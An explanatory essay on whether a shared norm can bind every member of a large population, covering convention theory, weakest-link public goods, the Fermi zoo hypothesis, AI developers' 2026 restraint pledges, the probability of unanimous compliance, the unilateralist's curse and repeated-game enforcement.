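# Whether a shared norm can be expected to bind every member of a large population

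## What it means for a norm to bind everyone

A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a population follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Queuing is a norm, and so is carrying litter home in most places. Social scientists mainly use norms to explain why most people in a group act alike even when some of them would gain by acting otherwise. A more ambitious use is to explain why nobody in a group does a certain thing, or to promise that nobody will. Some astronomers have suggested that alien civilisations all leave Earth alone because they share a rule against contact. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that development of the technology needs to slow down. Both ideas need a norm, or something with the same effect, to bind members who dislike it as well as those who agree with it.

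A single exception disproves the claim that no member of a population does what a norm forbids, while the claim that most members refrain can still be true. If 95 of a village's 100 households keep a rule, the rule is a success by ordinary standards. Yet the other five have each committed a breach, meaning an act by one member that violates the norm. The village has therefore missed unanimous restraint, the outcome in which no member does what the norm forbids, as it would have if only one household had broken the rule.

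More evidence that the norm is strong does not show that everyone will follow it. A strong norm influences most people, but unanimity depends on those it influences least. Those households are unlikely to be a random sample of the village. They will tend to be the ones the rule burdens most, or who care least what the neighbours think, so a reason for restraint that works on the first 95 may not work on the rest.

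### Norms, conventions, laws and physical limits

The usual starting point in philosophy is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), whose account *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes as arguably the received view. Lewis began from coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions to one another's and have more than one way of doing so. Which side of the road to drive on is the standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in five clauses. A regularity is a convention in a population when

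1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would have the same preference about some alternative regularity, incompatible with the first.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A driver who expects others to keep right does not want to drive on the left. Nobody gains by breaking the regularity, so it sustains itself.

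The word "everyone" in the first clause is part of a definition, so it can't establish that everyone actually conforms. If one driver in a country keeps left, the country has no convention of driving on the right under the strict wording, so an observer would have to know that every driver conforms before calling the regularity a convention. Lewis soon dropped the strict wording and allowed occasional exceptions. In *Convention: Reply to Jamieson* (1976), he took a convention in a population to be one in which all members, "or almost all", take part. He suggested saying that a convention exists merely *within* a population when only some smaller group takes part.

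For the same reason, a signed agreement is not necessarily a convention in Lewis's sense. The Third Hague Convention of 1907 bound its parties not to fight undeclared wars, but most of their later wars were undeclared. Lewis concluded that, despite its title, this was not a convention in his sense, because the parties did not generally refrain from such wars.

A driver gives up nothing by keeping right, but many rules require people to give something up, and these are the rules for which people need norms. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), reserves the term "social norm" for situations that combine a conflict of interest with a possible joint gain. One of her examples is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 apiece if both cooperate and 1 apiece if both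 defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Someone who cares only about their own payoff will defect whatever the other does. A person who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first and being the lone cooperator last. Such a person cooperates with a partner who seems likely to cooperate and defects against one who does not. For people with these preferences, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem much like the driver's, but only as long as they expect enough others to follow the norm.

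Her definition includes this condition. A rule is a social norm in a population if a "sufficiently large" part of the population knows of the rule and prefers to conform to it when they believe both that enough other people conform and that enough other people expect them to conform, and are perhaps ready to punish those who do not. The population actually follows the norm when enough of these people hold both beliefs.

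Under this definition, a village of 100 households can have a norm against dropping litter, and follow it, even if some households break it. One household may never have heard of the rule. Another knows the rule and does not care. A third would comply if others did, but thinks they don't. A fourth complies only when somebody might be watching, and a fifth means to comply but forgets. Bicchieri expects some opportunistic transgression wherever a norm runs against self-interest, and treats how much a norm can withstand as an empirical question whose answer varies between norms. The definition alone therefore shows that the existence of a norm against something does not imply that nobody does it.

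Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and others will respond with punishment, reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without treating it as a norm. The more important difference for unanimity is that some people would do better by breaking a norm, whereas people break conventions mainly through error or ignorance.

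Officials enforce a written law with formal penalties, whereas neighbours enforce a norm, if at all, with gossip, open censure or ostracism. A law backed by force can therefore bind even a household that does not care what anyone thinks. For example, a council that can send workers to mend a neglected stretch of sea wall does not need the owner's consent. It does need to know about the neglect and act before the storm, because fining the owner afterwards does not undo the flood.

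A physical limit leaves nobody any choice. Everyone breathes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but breathing is not a convention. Likewise, no rule explains why nobody travels faster than light. Population size, written N, therefore counts only the members who are able to commit a breach. If a physical limit stops everyone, N is zero and there is nothing for restraint to explain. If it stops nearly everyone, N is small, and whether the few who could commit a breach will hold back is still an open question.

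It can be hard to tell from outside which of these is at work. When a norm against something succeeds, the usual sign is that the behavior does not occur. Bicchieri notes that an observer cannot then say whether the norm or something else explains the absence without finding out what people believe and expect. A street may be free of litter because of a norm, because of a fine, or because the villagers have nothing to throw away.

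### How an outcome depends on compliance

Whether five breaches in a hundred matter depends on what the rule is for. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the relevant distinction in 1983, in work on public goods, the benefits that everyone in a community shares. Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can instead equal the smallest contribution. In a correction to that work, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), he gave both cases in one formula. Rank the individual contributions from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, x_N, and give each a weight:

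X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

If every weight is 1, X is the plain sum and the outcome is additive, meaning it improves in proportion to the number who comply. If w₁ is 1 and every other weight is zero, X equals the smallest contribution, and the outcome is weakest-link, meaning the least compliant member determines it. In intermediate cases the weights decline, so poor contributions count for more than good ones but do not alone determine the outcome. A contribution can be an act of restraint, such as not dropping a bottle.

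Many important outcomes fall between the ends of that range. A threshold outcome holds as long as enough members comply, and further compliance adds little. For example, once vaccination has made enough people immune, an outbreak dies away for lack of new hosts, which protects even those who refused the vaccine.

The village can have all three kinds of rule at once. Suppose that an outbreak dies out if at least 90 households vaccinate, and that each household maintains its own section of the village's only sea wall.

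| Households that comply | Litter (additive) | Vaccination (threshold of 90) | Sea wall (weakest link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Streets four-fifths clean | Outbreak spreads | Village floods |
| 95 | Streets mostly clean | Village protected | Village floods |
| 99 | Streets almost spotless | Village protected | Village floods |
| 100 | Streets clean | Village protected | Village stays dry |

Behaviour is the same across each row of the table, but the outcome depends on it in different ways. A figure such as "95 per cent compliance" therefore cannot be used to judge success unless the type of outcome is known. The type of outcome also determines whether further compliance helps. Winning over four more households after the 95th makes the streets a little cleaner, but it adds no protection against disease and does not make the village any drier.

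The wall comes from Hirshleifer's own example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island, Anarchia, each build a dyke along their own piece of shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. A careful resident gains nothing by building higher than a careless neighbour, and has no reason to build at all if the neighbour builds no dyke. But a household that neglects its stretch floods with the rest, so it has a motive to comply that a litterer lacks.

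Brooks also objects that nothing in the story prevents a worried resident from building a dyke all the way round their own land. It would cost more, but the resident would then stay dry whatever the neighbour did, and the island would no longer be a weakest-link case. The objection is sound, and it gives a test that applies beyond dykes. An outcome depends on the weakest link only if the other members can neither protect themselves separately from one member's breach nor repair the damage afterwards. The village wall meets this condition because the example stipulates that there is no other defence.

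The type of outcome also depends on how much one demands. One example of a weakest-link good that Brooks collects from the literature is an attractive village, where one eyesore spoils the view. With the same litter rule and the same households, the outcome is additive if the village is content with mostly clean streets, and weakest-link if it wants to win a prize for spotless ones. Anyone who claims that a norm will deliver an outcome needs to say which type they mean.

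### Two places where the question arises

The first is the Fermi question of why there is no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations if they are common and some could have spread through the Galaxy. The name comes from a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" Historians have disputed whether he meant it as a paradox and whether he deserves the credit. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives the current reasoning. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average. If life is common, and technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, other civilisations should have an average head start of about 2.5 billion years. Yet nobody has taken over the Earth,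 and Michael Hart inferred from this in 1975 that there are no such civilisations.

One proposed explanation for the silence of extraterrestrial civilisations is the zoo hypothesis, which holds that they know of us and have agreed or chosen not to make contact. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, expects such a policy to hold only if a single civilisation lies within contact range or a universal law or treaty forbids interference. The treaty version requires what Forgan calls uniformity of motive, the assumption that all civilisations share the motive that keeps them from expanding or making contact. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) extends the point to many other proposed explanations. Writers on the subject usually treat the silence as a weakest-link outcome, since a single civilisation could end it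 by breaking the treaty. This is true only of breaches that people on Earth would notice. A signal that nobody here has looked for, or a colony on the far side of the Galaxy, could violate the norm without ending the silence. Researchers also cannot ask the civilisations what they believe and expect, which is how one would normally establish that a norm, rather than an absence of civilisations, explains the silence.

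The other application is an agreed limit among AI developers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Any of them could slow down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that competition drives much of the progress, so the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and to some extent on government regulation. It lists rivalry at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Later that month six American companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and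 to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). These commitments concern oversight, and an agreed limit on what anyone builds would go further.

Bicchieri would expect every member of a group as small as six to be willing to follow the group's norm as long as the others do. But the relevant N is the number of developers who could exceed the limit, including those who haven't signed anything. People who hope for such a limit usually think it needs a weakest-link outcome, because one developer who builds a system beyond anyone's control could harm everybody. Others think restraint by the leading few would be enough.

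## The probability that nobody breaks the rule

### Members who decide independently

The simplest estimate of the chance of unanimous restraint treats each member's decision as unrelated to everyone else's. Let q be the breach probability, the chance that a given member breaches the norm over the period considered, and suppose for now that all N members have the same q. One member complies with probability 1 − q. Independent probabilities multiply, so two members both comply with probability (1 − q)², and all N comply with probability

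P(no breach) = (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 per cent, the chance that nobody breaks the rule is 0.90 for ten members, 0.37 for a hundred and 0.00004 for a thousand, although expected compliance is 99 per cent in every case. If q is 5 per cent for each of the village's 100 households, in line with the village's record of 95 compliers, the chance that all of them comply is 0.006.

When q is small, the formula is close to e^(−Nq), where e is about 2.718 and Nq is the expected number of breaches. The chance that no breach occurs is about 0.37 when one is expected and below 0.01 when five are expected.

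Setting P to one half gives the breach probability that a population can afford if it wants an even chance of unanimity:

q = 1 − (1/2)^(1/N) ≈ 0.69/N

Suppose each of a thousand members independently breaks the rule with probability q. For a 50 per cent chance that nobody breaks it, q must be about 0.069 per cent, which means 99.93 per cent compliance. A 95 per cent chance requires 99.995 per cent compliance. Each tenfold increase in the population requires about a tenfold cut in q to keep the same chance.

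Real members differ, so the chance that nobody breaches is the product of their separate probabilities of complying, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N). For a given average q, this product is largest when all members have the same q. With 100 identical members and a q of 1 per cent, the chance is 0.37. If ten members have a q of 10 per cent and the other 90 never breach, the average is the same but the chance falls slightly, to 0.35. If one member is certain to breach and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 per cent but the chance is zero.

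### The wait for the first breach

A breach probability means little without a stated period, since a member with a 1 per cent chance of breaching this year has a much larger chance over a century. If each member breaches at a constant rate of r per year, the N members together breach at a rate of Nr per year. The chance that nobody has breached after t years is then e^(−Nrt), and the first breach comes after 1/(Nr) years on average.

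At a rate of 5 per cent a year, a single member would go 20 years on average before breaching. Five members would go 4 years before one of them did, and 50 would go less than five months. The typical wait is shorter than these averages, because a few long waits pull them up. Half of groups of five would have their first breach within 2.8 years.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies this reasoning to technologies that might let a small group end a civilisation. In its model, each of E entities (individuals, coalitions or states) has a probability P per year of triggering the disaster. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years and the mean is about 1/(EP). Few people have had such power so far, but according to the paper, biotechnology could give it to thousands or millions. A million people who each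 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it would end their civilisation after about a year on average.

That formula depends only on the number of members multiplied by the number of years. Fifty members are therefore as likely to all keep the rule for one year as one member is to keep it for fifty. If the breach rate is constant, a rule with no end date will eventually be broken, however low the rate and however few the members.

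The rate may fall over time as people come to take a rule for granted or the temptation passes. If five members each start at 5 per cent a year and the rate halves every year, the expected number of breaches ever is only 0.36, and there is a 0.70 chance that none happens. If the rate halves every ten years instead, the chance is 0.03. A permanent rule is therefore possible in principle, but the risk has to fall quickly, and faster than N grows, which is a problem wherever the forbidden thing becomes easier to do.

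### Factions within a member

Counting members is harder than it looks, because a single country or civilisation can contain many groups that could each break the rule without anyone else's help. If it contains M such groups, it counts as M members.

Suppose that ten countries agree to a limit and that each contains 20 companies and agencies able to exceed it. If each of these groups has a 1 per cent chance of breaching the limit, independently of the others, then N is 200 and the chance that none does is 0.13. Counting only the ten countries, at 1 per cent each, would give 0.90. Keeping N at ten also gives 0.13 if each country is assigned its true breach probability, 1 − 0.99^20, which is 18 per cent. It is a mistake to estimate q from the sincerity of a country's leaders alone, because that ignores the groups they do not control.

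Writers on extraterrestrial civilisations have made the same point. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), an Oxford University news release, Stuart Armstrong suggests that an oppressed or ideologically motivated sub-group might want to expand while the central civilisation wants to prevent expansion. Such a group could be small. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* notes that one message or one spacecraft would be enough to break a ban on contact with Earth.

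*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) treats the assumption of a uniform motive as a "monocultural fallacy", because the motive would have to hold in every culture within each species. The argument comes from Hart, who also applied it to time. He pointed out that if a planet's inhabitants chose not to visit Earth in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might be more interested in space travel. Each new generation or government adds another chance that someone will break the rule, as another faction would.

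A breach is less likely if it needs two agencies to act together. If each would agree with an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance of a breach is one in 10,000. Safes with two keys rely on the same principle. But if both agencies report to the same minister, one order may lead both to agree, and multiplying their separate probabilities gives far too low a figure.

### When the same cause acts on everyone

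A single order from a shared minister can also keep both agencies from acting. This is correlated compliance, in which members comply because of a common cause, so if one complies, another is more likely to. The cause might be that every member gains by keeping to the rule, or that they all reason in the same way. Whatever the cause, putting the average q into (1 − q)^N no longer gives the probability that nobody breaks the rule.

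An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a common cause stops everyone from breaching, and a 1 per cent chance that the cause is absent and everyone breaches. Each member's breach probability is 1 per cent, as before, but the chance that nobody breaches is now 99 per cent, whether there are ten members or a billion.

Most cases will lie somewhere between this and full independence. A standard way to model them is to say that all members share one value of q but that nobody knows what it is. Given q, they still act independently. A probability distribution describes which values of q are likely, and a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and assigns to each q between 0 and 1 the density

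f(q) = q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. Dividing by it makes the total probability equal 1. The mean of q is a/(a + b).

For any particular q, the chance that nobody breaches is (1 − q)^N. The overall chance is the average of this over all values of q, weighted by f(q):

P(no breach) = ∫ (1 − q)^N f(q) dq
= ∫ q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b+N−1) dq / B(a, b)
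= B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The last step follows because the integral is another Beta function, with b + N in place of b. When a = 1, the ratio simplifies to b/(b + N).

Three populations with the same average breach probability of 1 per cent have very different prospects:

| Members | Independent, q = 1% | Shared q from Beta(1, 99) | Shared q from Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
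| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.0001 | 0.87 |

With a million independent members, the probability that nobody breaks the rule has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Under a Beta(1, 99) distribution, it rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is still too low to rely on. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99), it rises to 0.87.

The reason is that the two distributions spread their probability differently. Beta(1, 99) puts most of it on values of q around 1 per cent, and gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that q is below one in a million. Beta(0.01, 0.99) gives an 87 per cent chance that q is below one in a million. Its average is still 1 per cent because there is a small chance that q is very high, including a 0.7 per cent chance that it exceeds one half. In both cases, the chance that a million members all comply roughly equals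 the chance that q is below one in a million. The chance of unanimity in a large population therefore depends on how likely it is that q is almost zero for everyone, which cannot be worked out from average compliance alone.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* says that a spread in the yearly probabilities shortens a civilisation's expected survival. This is true of known differences between members, as with the one certain breacher among 100. Uncertainty about a q that all members share has the opposite effect, because a chance of unanimity that is already close to zero cannot fall much if q is higher than expected, but can rise a lot if q is far lower.

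The expected number of breaches is the same in all three populations, 10,000 among a million members. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99), most populations have no breaches, and the rest average about 75,000. A common cause makes failure rarer but more widespread when it happens. This matters little for a weakest-link outcome but a good deal for a threshold outcome.

A single breach is enough to overturn the favourable figure. Suppose someone starts with Beta(0.01, 0.99) and the first member they observe breaks the rule. Their distribution becomes Beta(1.01, 0.99), and the chance that a further million members will all comply drops from 0.87 to less than one in a million, because the breach is strong evidence that the common cause is missing or too weak. For someone who starts from Beta(1, 99), a clean record builds confidence slowly. After n members have all complied, the chance that the next N will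 too is (99 + n)/(99 + n + N), so nearly a million members must comply before there is an even chance that a million more will.

A common cause must also cover every way a breach could happen. Suppose that, in addition to the shared q, each member has an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaching through accident, madness or a misread instruction. For a million members, this multiplies the chance of unanimity by 0.37, reducing it from 0.87 to 0.32. If the independent chance is one in 100,000, the chance of unanimity falls to about 0.00004. Anyone who explains unanimous restraint by a shared motive therefore also needs to explain why nobody breaches in these other ways.

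### Breaches by agents with good aims

We have not yet explained where q comes from. Selfishness is the obvious source, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a population of altruists would have the same problem. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning agents to take an action too often when any one of them can take it on their own judgement.

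In the model, each of N agents can carry out an act that affects everyone. The act has a true value V to the common good, which is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows V, so each agent forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and acts if the estimate is positive.

Let the act be harmful, with V = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent wrongly judges the act to be good if its error is greater than 1, which has probability q = 0.16. By the independence formula, the probability that at least one agent acts is almost exactly one half with four agents, 1 − 0.84^5, or 0.58, with five, and 0.82 with ten.

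Fewer agents misjudge a worse act, but a larger population offsets this by raising the chance that at least one will. With V = −2, only about 2 per cent of agents misjudge the act, yet the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 0.90.

These agents are unbiased, in that their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The average of their estimates would be a good guide to the true value, and a better one as the group grew. But the most optimistic agent decides for everybody, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's worth is likely to win it and to pay too much.

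One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin is supposed to have said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism for themselves and published it. Whether publication did harm is debatable, but the case shows how easily one can undercount N, the number of parties able to break the rule.

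The same arithmetic applies to agreements that any one party can block. Suppose a treaty needs every state's signature and its true value is +1. With errors of the same size, the chance that at least one of five well-meaning states will judge it harmful and refuse to sign is 0.58, and with ten states it is 0.82. A group that tries to prevent breaches by getting everyone's consent to a rule may therefore fail to adopt the rule at all.

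### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for agents who are acting for the common good and find that any one of them could take or block a step alone. Each agent should reduce its likelihood of doing so "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse", where *ex ante* means before the outcome is known. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways to follow the principle.

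The agents can pool their information and arguments, although this may be slow and doesn't help if revealing the information is itself the dangerous act. An agent can also require a higher estimated value before acting. Suppose good and bad acts are equally common, with values normally distributed around zero, and the errors are as before. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The agents can also keep their own opinions but defer in their actions, for example to existing laws or a majority vote. If no vote is possible, an agent can consider how one would probably turn out.

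These methods can make a large difference. If five agents vote on the act with V = −1 and follow the majority, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 0.58 to 0.03.

The most common objection is that the principle would block good acts along with bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov as other beneficial unilateralists. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to it.

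Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes of lone actors may be more memorable than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government. They add that even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, this may be because it offset excessive deference to authority. This last reply concedes much of the objection, since it implies that the principle helps only where the tendency to act alone is stronger than the existing pressure to conform, which has to be judged case by case.

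In the model with four agents, a threshold of 1 lowers the chance that somebody carries out a harmful act with V = −1 from 0.50 to 0.09. It also lowers the chance that somebody carries out a beneficial act with V = +1, from almost 1 to 0.94. The threshold is therefore worthwhile if a harmful act does about as much damage as a beneficial one does good. The case for it is stronger if the harm is permanent, and much weaker for someone in Tubman's position, where most of the people with power to act had an interest in not acting. The list of famous dissenters is thus a fair reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but a weak reason to ignore it when a mistake would be irreversible.

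Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but questions how often it matters. He says any city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, but one seems very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiation and regulation already restrain such projects. Markets benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because the failures do society little harm. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing. Deferring to national law may not provide a safeguard because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, where countries regulate separately, the country with the most favourable view of the act is the most likely to allow it.

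Another reply is that sensible agents would correct for the curse without a principle. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a result about juries that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. Five scientists, for example, might each have to decide, without consulting the others, whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's private impression is right 75 per cent of the time. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the other four would publish on a good impression, their silence implies that all four had bad ones. For a scientist with a good impression, the chance that publication is good is then only 1 in 28, so a rational scientist stays silent.

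But if all of them reason this way, silence no longer reveals what the others think, and the scientist has a reason to publish after all. The solution is for each to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, one who has a good impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper is then 0.43, compared with 0.99 if each simply followed their own impression, and it settles near 0.42 as the group grows instead of approaching 1. This corrects the claim that large numbers of altruists are bound to make the mistake. By the post's own account, a 0.43 chance of failure is still poor, and a majority vote among the same 15 would cut it to 0.02. The calculation also requires every scientist to know how many others there are and to trust them to reason the same way.

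That dependence on the others is the most serious difficulty for a population that needs unanimity, because the principle of conformity is itself a norm that members may not follow. Bostrom and colleagues define a policy that lifts the curse as one that would do so if all agents in such situations adhered to it, but universal adherence is what is in doubt. In their example, four of five nations agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might exclude the fifth from voting, partly to give it a reason to cooperate, but the fifth could still act.

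Partial adherence still helps in a small group. If four of five agents abide by the vote and the fifth follows its own judgement, the chance that somebody carries out the act with V = −1 is 0.17, compared with 0.03 under full adherence and 0.58 without any vote. In a large population the benefit can almost disappear. If 990 of 1,000 agents adopt the principle so strictly that they never act, and the other ten follow their own estimates, adherence is 99 per cent, but the chance that somebody acts is still 0.82, the same as if the ten were the whole population. The principle also applies only to agents who are acting for the common good, so it gives no reason to stop to any of the ten who are acting for profit.

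## Whether members gain by keeping to the rule

Members who act for their own gain keep to a rule only if they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Game theorists mainly use repeated games to study when this condition holds. In these games, the same members face the same choice every round and can respond to what others did earlier.

### One defector among many

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which each member either complies or breaches in each round. A member's payoff is the fraction of members who comply, minus a fixed amount c if that member complies. If c is 0.6, everyone gets 0.4 when all comply and nothing when all breach. In a village of 100, a lone breacher gets 0.99. Complying raises a villager's own payoff by only 0.01 but lowers it by 0.6, so in a single round each villager does better to breach whatever the others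 do.

When rounds repeat, the others can threaten to stop complying. The simplest such threat is the grim trigger: everyone complies until somebody breaches, and then everyone breaches for ever. A villager who breaches gains 0.59 at once but loses 0.4 in every later round. How much the later rounds matter depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a member multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. The threat deters a breach if

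c − 1/N ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (1 − c)

The left side is the gain from one breach, and the right side is the present value of the rounds lost. With c at 0.6, δ must be at least 0.20 for two members, 0.56 for ten and 0.596 for 100. δ never has to exceed 0.6, however large the group.

David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each sees that the project ends if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people cannot. In the model, a thousand people can drain the meadow, provided that everyone sees every failure and responds by abandoning the work. The survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) confirms that the patience required does not depend on the size of the group when members observe one another perfectly. It adds that perfect observation is already a strong assumption in a small group and an extreme one in a large group.

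Accidental breaches are a problem even when every breach is observed. If each of 100 members breaches by mistake with a probability of 1 per cent per round, a round passes without a breach only 37 per cent of the time, so a grim trigger would usually end all compliance within two rounds. The group therefore has to overlook some breaches. But if the villagers keep complying as long as no more than five of them breached in the last round, then, leaving mistakes aside, up to five can breach every round without consequence while the rest comply. This gives five villagers a reason to breach, which does little harm if the rule concerns litter but floods the village if it concerns the sea wall.

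The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson studied strategies of this kind in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). In their model, members comply as long as enough others did so last time, and more successful strategies become more common. They found that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. Tolerant strategies are displaced by members who always breach. Strict strategies can persist once nearly everyone has adopted them, but they have trouble spreading when rare, because they do well only in groups where everyone else is strict too. If 10 per cent of a population is strict and groups form at random, a strict member of a pair has a 1 in 10 chance of having a strict partner. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are strict is one in a billion.

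### Enforcement among strangers

In most large populations nobody watches the whole group. Economists model this by having members pair off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each member sees what their partner does but not who the partner is. It seems that a member who breaks the rule could move on to the next stranger unpunished.

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed how such a population can still deter breaches. Each member complies until a partner breaches, and from then on breaches with everyone. The first victim breaches with their next partner, who then does the same, and the breaches spread like an infection, so the member who started them meets more and more partners who breach. Since the number of breachers can at most double each round, it takes at least 10 rounds for breaching to reach everyone in a population of a thousand, and at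 least 20 in a population of a million. According to Wolitzky, the patience members need for the threat to work grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that such a population is less fragile than economists had thought, although one mistake would seem to be enough to ruin it. If compliance restarts from time to time after a collapse, the arrangement survives a low rate of errors and remains nearly efficient. How low the rate must be depends on the size of the population. The result applies to a fixed population as its error rate falls towards zero, and Wolitzky notes that it fails if the expected number of errors per round stays constant while the population grows.

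Members who never comply do more damage than members who slip. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, which assumes that each member has a small, independent chance of being someone who always breaches. However small that chance, the rational members of a large enough population almost always breach too, no matter how patient they are.

Suppose a rational member imitates the incorrigible members. A population with 50 incorrigible members then behaves exactly as it would with 51. In a large population, 50 and 51 are about equally likely, so the others' response cannot differ much on average between the two cases. The imitator therefore provokes almost no extra punishment and avoids the burden of complying in every round. Every other rational member can reason in the same way.

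If the only sanction is a general collapse of compliance, a few members who never comply can remove the others' reason to comply, as well as prevent unanimous restraint. In related work on populations that contain defectors, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that compliance among the rest can survive if the group can punish defectors without punishing everyone else as severely.

To do that, the group must know who the defectors are, and recognising a partner's face is not enough. If any two members rarely meet, each learns one person's behaviour per round and would need a number of rounds proportional to the population's size to keep track of everybody. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that compliance collapses in this case too, unless members can talk. If members can tell each new partner how all the others have behaved, they pass on far more than one observation, and a large population can again sustain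 compliance. Kandori had similarly found that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that the community updates systematically.

### What monitoring must reveal

Groups often observe only a total, such as the amount of litter in the streets or the level of pollution in a river. Suppose that each of 100 members has a 10 per cent chance of breaching by accident, so that ten breaches in a round is normal. If the group punished everyone whenever it counted more than ten, a deliberate breach would raise the chance of punishment by 12 percentage points. But the group would punish in 42 per cent of rounds even if nobody breached on purpose, which would destroy much of what the members gain from complying. If it waited until it counted 20, it would punish in only 0.2 per cent of such rounds, but a deliberate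 breach would raise the chance by only 0.2 points, which would deter almost nobody.

Collective punishment deters less in a larger group. With 10,000 members and a limit set at the average of 1,000 breaches, a deliberate breach raises the chance of punishment by 1.2 percentage points. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishments of this sort cannot work in a large group with independent accidents unless its members' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), is exponentially large compared with the number of members. They regard this as an impossibility result for practical purposes.

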